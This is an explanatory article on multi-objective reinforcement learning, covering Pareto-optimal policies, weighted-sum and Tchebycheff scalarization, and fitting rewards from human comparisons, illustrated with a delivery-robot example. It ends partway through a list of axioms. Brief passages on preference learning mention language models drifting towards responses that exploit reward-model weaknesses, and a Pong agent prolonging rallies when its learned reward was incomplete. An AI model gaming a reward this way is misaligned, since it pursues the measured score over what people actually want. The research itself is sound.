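# Multi-objective reinforcement learning, Pareto-optimal policies, and learning objective weights from preferences

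## Background: rewards, policies and comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several numbers at each step, one for each quantity that matters. These quantities, called objectives, often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday examples. A car trip may be faster and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more. A reservoir that holds back water for the irrigation season is more likely to flood the shore, and a wind turbine run for maximum power wears out sooner.

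### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) lists its six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

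*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the subject with a thermostat, which is about the simplest example. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The transitions are the physics of the room, which the thermostat influences but does not control. A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a deterministic policy because it always gives the same action for a given state.

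The agent's aim is to collect reward over the whole run, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the rewards are $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}.$$

With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. One that needs three steps to warm the room, and earns 1 per step only after that, has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Discounting therefore gives a higher return to the policy that warms the room sooner. It also keeps the endless sum finite.

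The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because rooms lose heat unpredictably and robots slip. The value of a policy π, written $V^\pi$, is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. With a single reward, one policy's value from a given starting point is always higher than, lower than or equal to another's, so any two policies can be compared. Roijers and colleagues also cite a classical theorem that finite single-reward problems with discounted returns always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

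### Rewards as vectors

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one of the six parts. The reward function now returns a list of numbers, the reward vector, with one entry for each objective. Summing and discounting work as before, entry by entry, and the result is a value vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right].$$

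Bold letters mark vectors, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the policy π. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the return, a random vector that can differ between runs, from the value vector, which is the return's average. A safety value of 6 might mean a return of 6 on every run, or 12 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

Engineers often use a single number as the reward instead of a vector. For the reservoir, they might add together a large penalty for floods, a small reward for each unit of power and a small penalty for each day of unmet irrigation demand. Then they train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the penalties and rewards until the behaviour looks acceptable. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial and error as nearly universal among expert practitioners and warns that small adjustments can produce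 drastically different behaviour after retraining.

Keeping the objectives separate also makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has broken a vase. With a single reward, the robot's estimates could show only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, they could show that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase almost to nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object either that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or that the estimate was right but a slightly higher chance of a harmless bump was worth accepting to save the vase.

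A value vector still leaves out much of how a policy behaves. Mone and colleagues built a small grid world in which a submarine trades the worth of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, with treasures on both sides of the map. Policies with similar values can send the submarine in opposite directions. If the left side were a country's territorial water, the direction would matter a lot, but no one could tell it from the values alone.

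### A delivery robot with five policies

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a busy building. It has two objectives, speed and safety, and more of each is better. It has only five deterministic policies to choose from.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7.5 |
| D | 1 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 5 |

Each number is a discounted sum of rewards, as in the thermostat example. With γ = 0.9, for example, policy A would score (10, 1) if it earned 1 for speed and 0.1 for safety at every step, and policy B would score (7, 6) if it earned 0.7 and 0.6.

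The five policies in the table form ten pairs, and one policy is better on both objectives in only two of them. B and C are each faster and safer than E, so nobody who wants more of each objective would pick E when B or C is available. Researchers say that B and C Pareto-dominate E. In each of the other eight pairs, one policy is faster and the other safer. Moving from A to B gives up 3 units of speed for 5 of safety. Moving from B to C gives up another 3 units of speed for only 1.5 of safety, and moving from C to D gives up 3 more for 2.5. Whether any of these trades is worthwhile depends on how many units of speed a unit of safety is worth, which the table doesn't show. Someone sending an urgent part across an empty warehouse might well choose A, while a hospital would probably want D.

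So the value vectors only partially order the policies. Roijers and colleagues write that finding the best one requires additional information about how to prioritize the objectives.

Physical robots also face these trade-offs. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that carries a loose stack of objects over a 10-metre course, with one objective for moving as commanded and another for keeping the load on its back. A single training run produced behaviour for every weighting of the two objectives, and the experimenters tested 21 weightings. When the load objective had at least 0.4 of the total weight, the robot showed a graded range of trade-offs. Below 0.4, it often dropped the load, which ended the trial, so those weightings were mathematically valid but unsuitable for steady operation.

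### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The missing information has to come from people. Asking them how much each objective matters forces them to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues point out can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Few people could say how many units of speed a unit of safety is worth to them, but most could watch two deliveries and say which one they preferred. Each such answer is a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is preference data.

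People are not perfectly consistent, so a method that learns from comparisons needs some account of how the answers come about. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way of scoring tournaments. It starts from the assumption that each option has a utility for the person, a single number by which the person ranks outcomes. If options i and j have utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$, the probability that the person prefers i is

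$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. Elo chess ratings work the same way, converting the gap between two players' scores into the chance that one beats the other.

If a customer's utility for a policy is the average of its speed and safety, policy B has utility 6.5 and policy A has 5.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the customer picks B over A about 73% of the time. Policy E has utility 4, so the difference is 2.5 and the customer picks B over E about 92% of the time. Policies A and D both have utility 5.5, so the customer picks each half the time. The formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so adding 100 to both would not change these probabilities. This is one of several limits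 on what comparisons can determine.

### Fitting a reward, then training a policy

Comparisons can replace a reward that nobody knows how to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for fairly complex behaviour.

The first is to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to the comparisons. People in the experiments watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. They could also mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. The utility of a clip is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the moments in it, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the two sums into a probability. Training then adjusts the network so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as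 possible. For each comparison with a clear winner the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma(\hat{u}_{\text{chosen}} - \hat{u}_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where the hats mark the model's estimates. If the model puts the chosen clip one unit ahead, this loss is about 0.31. If it puts the chosen clip one unit behind, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. Christiano and colleagues made one concession to human error. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however lopsided the pair.

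The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions in place of a reward from the environment. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned most of the games to a substantial degree, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to measure against, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make.

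The two steps work better when they alternate than when each is done once. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent was trained to maximise that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons of the agent's current behaviour reduces this problem.

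The same method later became a standard part of training language models, with the prompt treated as the state and the whole response as the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a penalty that developers usually add in the second step to keep the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

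One of Liu and colleagues' examples also shows that a single preference can have several possible reasons. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. This choice may reflect accuracy, completeness or the caution about dates, and an ordinary reward model combines them all into a single score.

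### Two questions

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *LEMUR* that multi-objective methods typically assume a known reward function for each objective, while research on learning from preferences has largely dealt with one objective at a time. These two lines of work raise two questions. The first is what counts as a good trade-off when the reward for each objective is given, and how an algorithm can find the good ones. The second is whether an agent can learn the trade-off itself from people's comparisons.

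The second question is easier when the delivery robot's designers already have a table of speed and safety values and only need to learn from customers' answers how much weight to give each objective. It is harder when they don't know these values either and must infer both the values and the weights from the answers alone.

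## Pareto-optimal policies and what a weighted sum can reach

Since B and C dominate the delivery robot's policy E, the choice is among the other four. The usual approach is to give each objective a weight, add up the weighted values and pick the policy with the highest total. This never selects C, whatever the weights. Whether that is a problem depends largely on whether the robot may choose between policies at random.

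### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In symbols, π dominates π′ if

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every objective } i \quad\text{and}\quad V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some objective } j.$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies. Among the robot's five deterministic policies, A, B, C and D are Pareto-optimal, so the front is the four points (10, 1), (7, 6), (4, 7.5) and (1, 10).

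Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are available. A policy that is Pareto-optimal among five alternatives can lose that status when a sixth is added, even though its behaviour has not changed.

### What a weighted sum selects

A scalarization function turns a vector of values into one number. The linear kind multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = w_1V_1^\pi + w_2V_2^\pi + \dots + w_nV_n^\pi.$$

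The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so if the robot's weight on speed is w, its weight on safety is 1 − w. Policy A then scores 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 9w | w is 0.625 or more |
| B | 6 + w | w is between 0.4 and 0.625 |
| C | 7.5 − 3.5w | never |
| D | 10 − 9w | w is 0.4 or less |
| E | 5 − 2w | never |

C beats B only when w is below one third, and it beats D only when w is above about 0.45, so no weight meets both conditions. C comes closest at w = 0.4, where it scores 6.1 and both B and D score 6.4.

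The reason is visible on a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line up and to the right. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. The straight line between B and D has a safety of 8 at a speed of 4. C has the same speed but a safety of only 7.5, so it lies below that line, and any equal-sum line moving outward passes C before it has passed both B and D.

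In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. (In geometry, the term means the region formed by all weighted averages of a set of points.) A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights, so it can leave out policies that only tie with others. For the robot's deterministic policies, both sets are A, B and D.

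Someone might still prefer C. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with a site for each of two minerals and a third site that yields some of both. The third site may produce too little to be the best choice under any weighted sum, yet the owner may want it because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives another small example, with three policies that do not dominate one another, only two of which can be found using linear weights.

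The effect of a weight also depends on the objective's units. With equal weights, the robot's best policy is B, which scores 6.5. If an engineer records safety on a scale ten times finer, D's safety becomes 100 and B's becomes 60, and equal weights now favour D by 50.5 to 33.5, although neither the policies nor the customer's wishes have changed. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an objective has half the influence.

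### Mixing policies

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each run, and follows B on heads and D on tails. Its expected speed is (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and its expected safety is (6 + 10)/2 = 8. This mixture dominates C, which has the same speed and a safety of 7.5. Any mixture that uses B on 50% to 62.5% of runs and D on the rest also dominates C. If the robot may randomise, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, so it is no loss that maximising a weighted sum never selects C.

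A mixture can be worse than a single policy. Tossing a coin between A and D gives (5.5, 5.5), which is worse than B on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues note that the policies in a mixture should be neighbours on the outer boundary, as B and D are.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) work through a larger case in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. A spaceship must deliver a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. It can travel each way by a direct route, a slow safe route or an unreliable teleporter, which makes nine deterministic policies. Going out directly and returning by the safe route succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. None of the other eight policies dominates this one, but no choice of weights makes it optimal, because a mixture of two others is better on both objectives. Teleporting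 out and returning safely succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units, while the safe route both ways always succeeds and takes 22. Choosing the teleporting policy with probability 0.65 and the fully safe one with probability 0.35 succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.225 units on average.

These values are averages, however. The half-and-half robot behaves like B on half its runs and like D on the other half, so no single delivery resembles (4, 8). Vamplew and colleagues warn that many problems need more consistent behaviour. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical. Grand-Clément (2026) adds in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners.

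An agent can sometimes get a similar benefit by alternating between actions instead of choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action has value (10, 10), while alternating between the other two, starting with the first, has value of about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy is deterministic, but its action depends on the time step as well as the state.

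### Why the attainable values have flat sides

The robot's case is an instance of a general result about Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, discounted returns, and the same transition probabilities for every objective. If policies may be stochastic, the attainable value vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, finitely many corners, and no dents. With two objectives, it is normally a polygon. Every corner is the value vector of some deterministic policy.

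Grand-Clément's proof is based on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value on any objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of them. The frequencies must be non-negative, and an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. These conditions are a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, and its corners come from deterministic policies. A linear function maps one polytope to another, so the possible values also form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies.

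For the robot, the polygon has corners at A, B, D and E, with C inside. The Pareto front is now the polygon's upper-right boundary, which consists of the line segments from D to B and from B to A.

The robot can randomise at each step instead of tossing its coin at the start of the run. In each state, it takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the frequencies for the state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) show in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the values of such policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, form a convex set. They write that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade, although the result also follows from older work on constrained decision processes.

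Often the agent needs to randomise in only one state. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to policies that differ in a single state. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) find the same structure for long-run average costs and give a formula for the mixing probability. If B and D differed only at one junction, the robot would need to randomise only there. The probability would generally not be one half, because the two policies may reach the junction at different rates.

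When the agent must use a deterministic policy, a weighted sum can recover only the convex regions of the front. For stochastic policies in the setting above, the front has no other regions. Recent papers still often describe the dents as a basic weakness of weighted sums. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, calls it well established that linear scalarization recovers only the convex regions. The setting does matter, however. Grand-Clément gives an example with transition probabilities that differ between objectives, where no policy that depends only on the current state reaches the front, even if it randomises. Always taking the first action has the value (1, 0), while taking it once and then switching to the second action has the value (1, 2).

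### Ties and zero weights

Even without dents, a weighted sum gives poor control over which policy an algorithm returns. All the mixtures of B and D lie on one edge of the polygon, and at w = 0.4 they all score 6.4, so an algorithm run with that weight may return any of them. At w = 0.399 it returns D, and at w = 0.401 it returns B. So no choice of weight guarantees (4, 8).

Lu and colleagues show that the robot is typical in this respect. Almost all points on a front need stochastic policies, but for almost all weights the best point is a corner, which a deterministic policy can reach. They break ties between policies by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward.

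Zero weights cause another kind of tie. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* with five actions. The first has rewards (0.8, 0.2), the second has (0.8, 0.7), and the other three have at most 0.3 on the first objective. With all the weight on the first objective, the first two actions both score 0.8, although the second is better. The first action is only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative beats it on every objective. Moving even 1% of the weight to the second objective breaks the tie, with the second action scoring 0.799 and the first 0.794.

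If every weight is positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for the case where the attainable values form a polytope: every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some set of positive weights, possibly in a tie. The converse can fail without the polytope's flat sides. For example, if the attainable values filled a quarter disc of radius 1 with its corner at the origin, the point (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but it would maximize the weighted sum only when the second weight was zero.

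### Tchebycheff scalarization

A different formula can pick out C, and can also pick out individual points along a flat edge. It bears the name of the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, in one of several spellings. Tchebycheff scalarization starts from a reference point **z** that is at least as good as the best attainable value on each objective. For the robot this could be (10, 10), which no policy achieves. It then scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall, and the lowest score wins:

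$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i^\pi).$$

Policy C falls short of the reference by 6 on speed and 2.5 on safety. With a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, its weighted shortfalls are 1.8 and 1.75, so its score is the larger of the two, 1.8. D scores 2.7, B scores 2.8, E scores 3.5 and A scores 6.3. C is selected because it has the lowest score, whereas a weighted sum with the same weights selects D.

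If the robot may randomise, the same weights select a mixture of about 59% B and 41% D. Its value is roughly (4.52, 7.65), which dominates C. A small change in the weights changes the mixture only slightly, which is why Qiu and colleagues prefer the Tchebycheff formula. They prove that, with positive weights, the formula can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise.

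The formula can also produce weakly Pareto-optimal policies, because only the largest shortfall counts. Suppose the robot had a sixth policy with speed 6 and safety 6. With equal weights, it would score 2. Policy B also scores 2, since its safety is the same and its extra speed has no effect. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a very small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the dominating policy.

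The formula is harder to use in reinforcement learning than a weighted sum because it has to be applied to the total reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a reference point of (3, 3), equal weights, no discounting, and an agent that receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), which matches the reference point and has no shortfall. Scoring the two rewards separately and adding the scores gives a shortfall of 3.03. Standard algorithms treat the score of a run as the sum of the scores of its steps, so they would optimize the wrong quantity.

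The reference point is also hard to set. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that the best attainable value on each objective is usually unknown before training, so its experiments used an estimate that changed during training. A smoothed version of the Tchebycheff formula still gave the most robust results in those experiments on fronts with large dents. In the discrete environments tested in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Tchebycheff formula found policies that linear weights had missed, but many different weight settings led to policies that had already been found.

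### When a set of policies is useful

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which combining the objectives into one reward before training is impossible, impractical or undesirable. Two of them require a set of policies.

In the unknown-weights setting, the weights become known only after training. One example is a public transport system that tries to reduce both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a price on the time commuters lose, and the operator must buy pollution credits at a market price that keeps changing. Computing a new plan every day may take too long for a complex network, so the operator can compute a convex coverage set once and pick the best policy from it when each day's price is known.

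In decision support, people don't write down the weights. For example, a new train line might make the network more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and committee members may disagree about how much the view matters. Planners can show them a set of alternatives and their consequences, and the members can choose one without agreeing on a formula.

When the weights are known, only one policy is needed. If the overall score is a weighted sum, an engineer can multiply each reward by its weight, add the results, and use an ordinary single-objective algorithm. Special methods are useful when the score is non-linear, as in the Tchebycheff example. Hayes and colleagues extend the list to six situations, adding interactive decision support, preferences that change over time, and a cycle of review and adjustment.

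### Whether Pareto optimality is the right target

Many papers take the Pareto front as the goal without justifying it. The justification is that it requires very little knowledge of what people want. If a person's utility is strictly increasing, meaning that it rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, then the policy with the highest utility must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher utility. Luo and Pappas also show that this best policy never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for the robot.

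But Pareto optimality doesn't rank the remaining policies, and some of them may be terrible. Policy A is Pareto-optimal with a safety of 1. For a hospital that puts a weight of 0.1 on speed, A scores 1.9, E scores 4.8 and D scores 9.1, even though E is the only policy that is not Pareto-optimal. An algorithm guaranteed only to find a Pareto-optimal policy could return A.

The criterion also rejects less and less as the number of objectives grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) explain why in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* Take two random options and suppose that each is equally likely to be better on any objective, independently of the others. With m objectives, the chance that one option dominates the other is

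$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}.$$

If objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is one half for two objectives, 1 in 64 for seven, and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. In small artificial problems with ten yes-or-no decisions each, the researchers found that fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Real objectives are rarely independent, and dominance is more common when they tend to improve together. Still, some real problems have many objectives. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that considers about seventeen for the purchase of a military tank.

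Adding an objective can make a dominated policy Pareto-optimal. For example, E would become Pareto-optimal if the building's managers added quietness as a third objective and E were the quietest policy. A Pareto-optimal policy can become dominated after such an addition only if another policy has exactly the same values on all the old objectives.

One way to shorten the list is to keep just enough policies that, for every possible policy, at least one on the list falls short of it by no more than a fixed tolerance on any objective. For example, with a tolerance of 1.5, B can stand in for C. Another way is to make an assumption about fairness, such as that the more evenly balanced of two policies with the same total value is better. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) argues that problems with many objectives need some order of preference among the undominated options,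 but warns that constantly favouring certain objectives during a search may cause it to miss better solutions.

Roijers and colleagues identify when the whole front is needed. If the utility is a weighted sum, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough. The same set is enough for any increasing function of the value vector if the agent may randomise, because mixing policies from the set produces the rest of the front. A full set of Pareto-optimal policies, including those whose actions depend on the time step, is needed only when the utility may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic, so the robot needs to keep C only in that case.

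Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend first establishing what is known about the user's utility and which kinds of policy are acceptable, then using that to decide which policies to look for. Even rough knowledge can narrow the search considerably. If a hospital's utility is a weighted sum and it would never put more than 0.3 of the weight on speed, it needs only policy D.

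## The overall reward as a function of the objectives

To look for the policy a person would want, an agent needs an assumption about how that person combines the objectives. Usually, it assumes that a scalarization function turns the objective values into the person's utility. For the delivery robot, a customer's utility would be some function of speed and safety, even if the customer couldn't write that function down. Roijers and colleagues argue that the function may be hidden in the user's thought process, but that anyone who chooses one policy has in effect applied it.

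For the agent, it matters a great deal whether this function is linear and whether the customer cares about the average over many deliveries or about each delivery separately.

### Utility first or Pareto front first

Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from what is known about the user's utility, an example of what Roijers and colleagues call the utility-based approach. The alternative is the axiomatic approach, in which the Pareto front is the goal from the start.

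The two approaches differ when the designer knows more about the utility than that it rises with every objective. For example, Hayes and colleagues note that if the objectives are amounts of goods traded on an open market, the utility is typically linear, with the prices as weights. A convex coverage set is then enough, and for the delivery robot this set leaves out policy C. Hayes and colleagues also object that the Pareto front is often too large to compute, and that an algorithm may spend much of its time on policies with very low utility for the user.

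However, the utility-based approach depends on its assumption being correct. If the designer wrongly assumes a linear function, the customer never sees policy C. The Pareto front is safer in this respect, but it still assumes that utility rises with the objectives. Roijers and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a designer who knew nothing else about utility would have no grounds for discarding any policy.

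### Why a linear function is easier

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a single reward, it gives the best value attainable from a state s:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a, and R is the reward for that step. The best value is the next reward plus the discounted best value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation omits the reward the agent has already collected because it adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best.

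A linear scalarization function preserves this property, because weighting the total gives the same result as weighting each step and then adding:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right].$$

A weighted sum of the rewards defines an ordinary single-objective problem. With a non-linear function, past reward can change which action is best. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the utility is the smaller of the totals for two objectives. The agent reaches a state where one action yields (4, 4) and another yields (0, 5), and the better action depends on which of two possible pairs of totals it has already accumulated.

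| Collected so far | Total after (4, 4) | Total after (0, 5) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 | (4, 4) |
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 | (0, 5) |

The state is the same in both rows, so a policy that depends only on the state can't choose correctly in both. The Bellman equation would also give the wrong value. In the second row, the total so far has utility 0 and the next step alone has utility at most 4, so the equation would give 4, but the best attainable utility is 5.

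### The utility of the average and the average utility

Suppose a policy has an equal chance of returning (10, 0) or (0, 10) on each run, and a customer's utility is min(speed, safety), the smaller of the two values. There are two ways to score this policy:

- **Utility of the average:** The average return is (5, 5), so the utility is 5.
- **Average utility:** Every run has a utility of 0, so the average is 0.

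If **G** is the return vector from a run, the utility of the average return is $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, called scalarised expected returns (SER), and the average utility is $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two are equal if u is linear. If u is concave, as the minimum is, ESR is never higher than SER.

Which criterion is appropriate depends on how the person will use the policy. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late arrivals by arriving early on other days, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once also cares about the utility of a single outcome. Hayes and colleagues noted in 2021 that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning used the utility of the average and that the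 other criterion had been studied far too little.

The choice can change which policy is best. Suppose each of the delivery robot's five policies gives the same return on every run, and the customer's utility is again the minimum. Policy B, at (7, 6), has a utility of 6. A mixture that uses B on 90% of runs and D on 10% has an average return of (6.4, 6.4), so it is better than B if the customer cares about the average return. But a run of D has a utility of only 1, so the mixture's average utility is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, which is lower than B's.

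This also limits the argument that a robot that is allowed to randomise does not need C. Mixtures of B and D dominate C only on average. If a customer applies the earlier Tchebycheff formula to each delivery separately, with weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, C scores better than both B and D. That customer will therefore prefer C to any mixture of them.

### Keeping track of the reward so far

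An agent can still maximise average utility by working backwards from the end of a run, provided it keeps track of what it has collected. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a version of the Bellman equation for this. The value now depends on the state s, the accumulated reward vector **R**, and the number of steps left, t, out of a total of T:

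$$V^*(s,\mathbf{R},0) = u(\mathbf{R}),$$

$$V^*(s,\mathbf{R},t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\;V^*\!\left(s',\;\mathbf{R}+\gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\;t-1\right).$$

The utility function appears only in the first line, which applies when no steps are left. While steps remain, each action adds its discounted reward to the running total.

In one example, a robot taxi serves two neighbourhoods, and the rides in each are a separate objective. The taxi starts in the first neighbourhood with three time steps left, and a ride or a trip between neighbourhoods takes one step. It can finish with (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). No weighted sum selects (1, 1), but the geometric mean, which for two objectives is the square root of their product, gives it a score of 1 and the others 0. Under the geometric mean, the best first action is to give a ride. The taxi is then in the same place with two steps left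 and a total of (1, 0), but it should now drive to the other neighbourhood, because a second local ride would leave no time to serve anyone there.

The difficulty is the number of possible totals, so Peng and colleagues round them to a grid. They prove that a fine enough grid gives a nearly optimal policy when the utility function is smooth. The running time grows in proportion to $(T/\alpha)^d$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the grid spacing and $d$ is the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, this factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

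They tested the method on a larger taxi task, with a separate queue of passengers for each objective. Judged by the geometric mean, it scored 7.6 with two queues and 2.3 with five, while the best alternative in each case scored 6.4 and 1.2. A policy trained on an equally weighted sum scored 0 throughout, so it always left at least one queue unserved. Judged by the minimum over two queues, however, the new method scored 3.0, while a policy that switched between the queues at fixed intervals scored 4.1. These experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

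### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. The hypothesis allows for people having several objectives, but implies that some single reward can always represent them. If that is true, multi-objective methods are convenient but not necessary.

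Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
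- **Transitivity:** Someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
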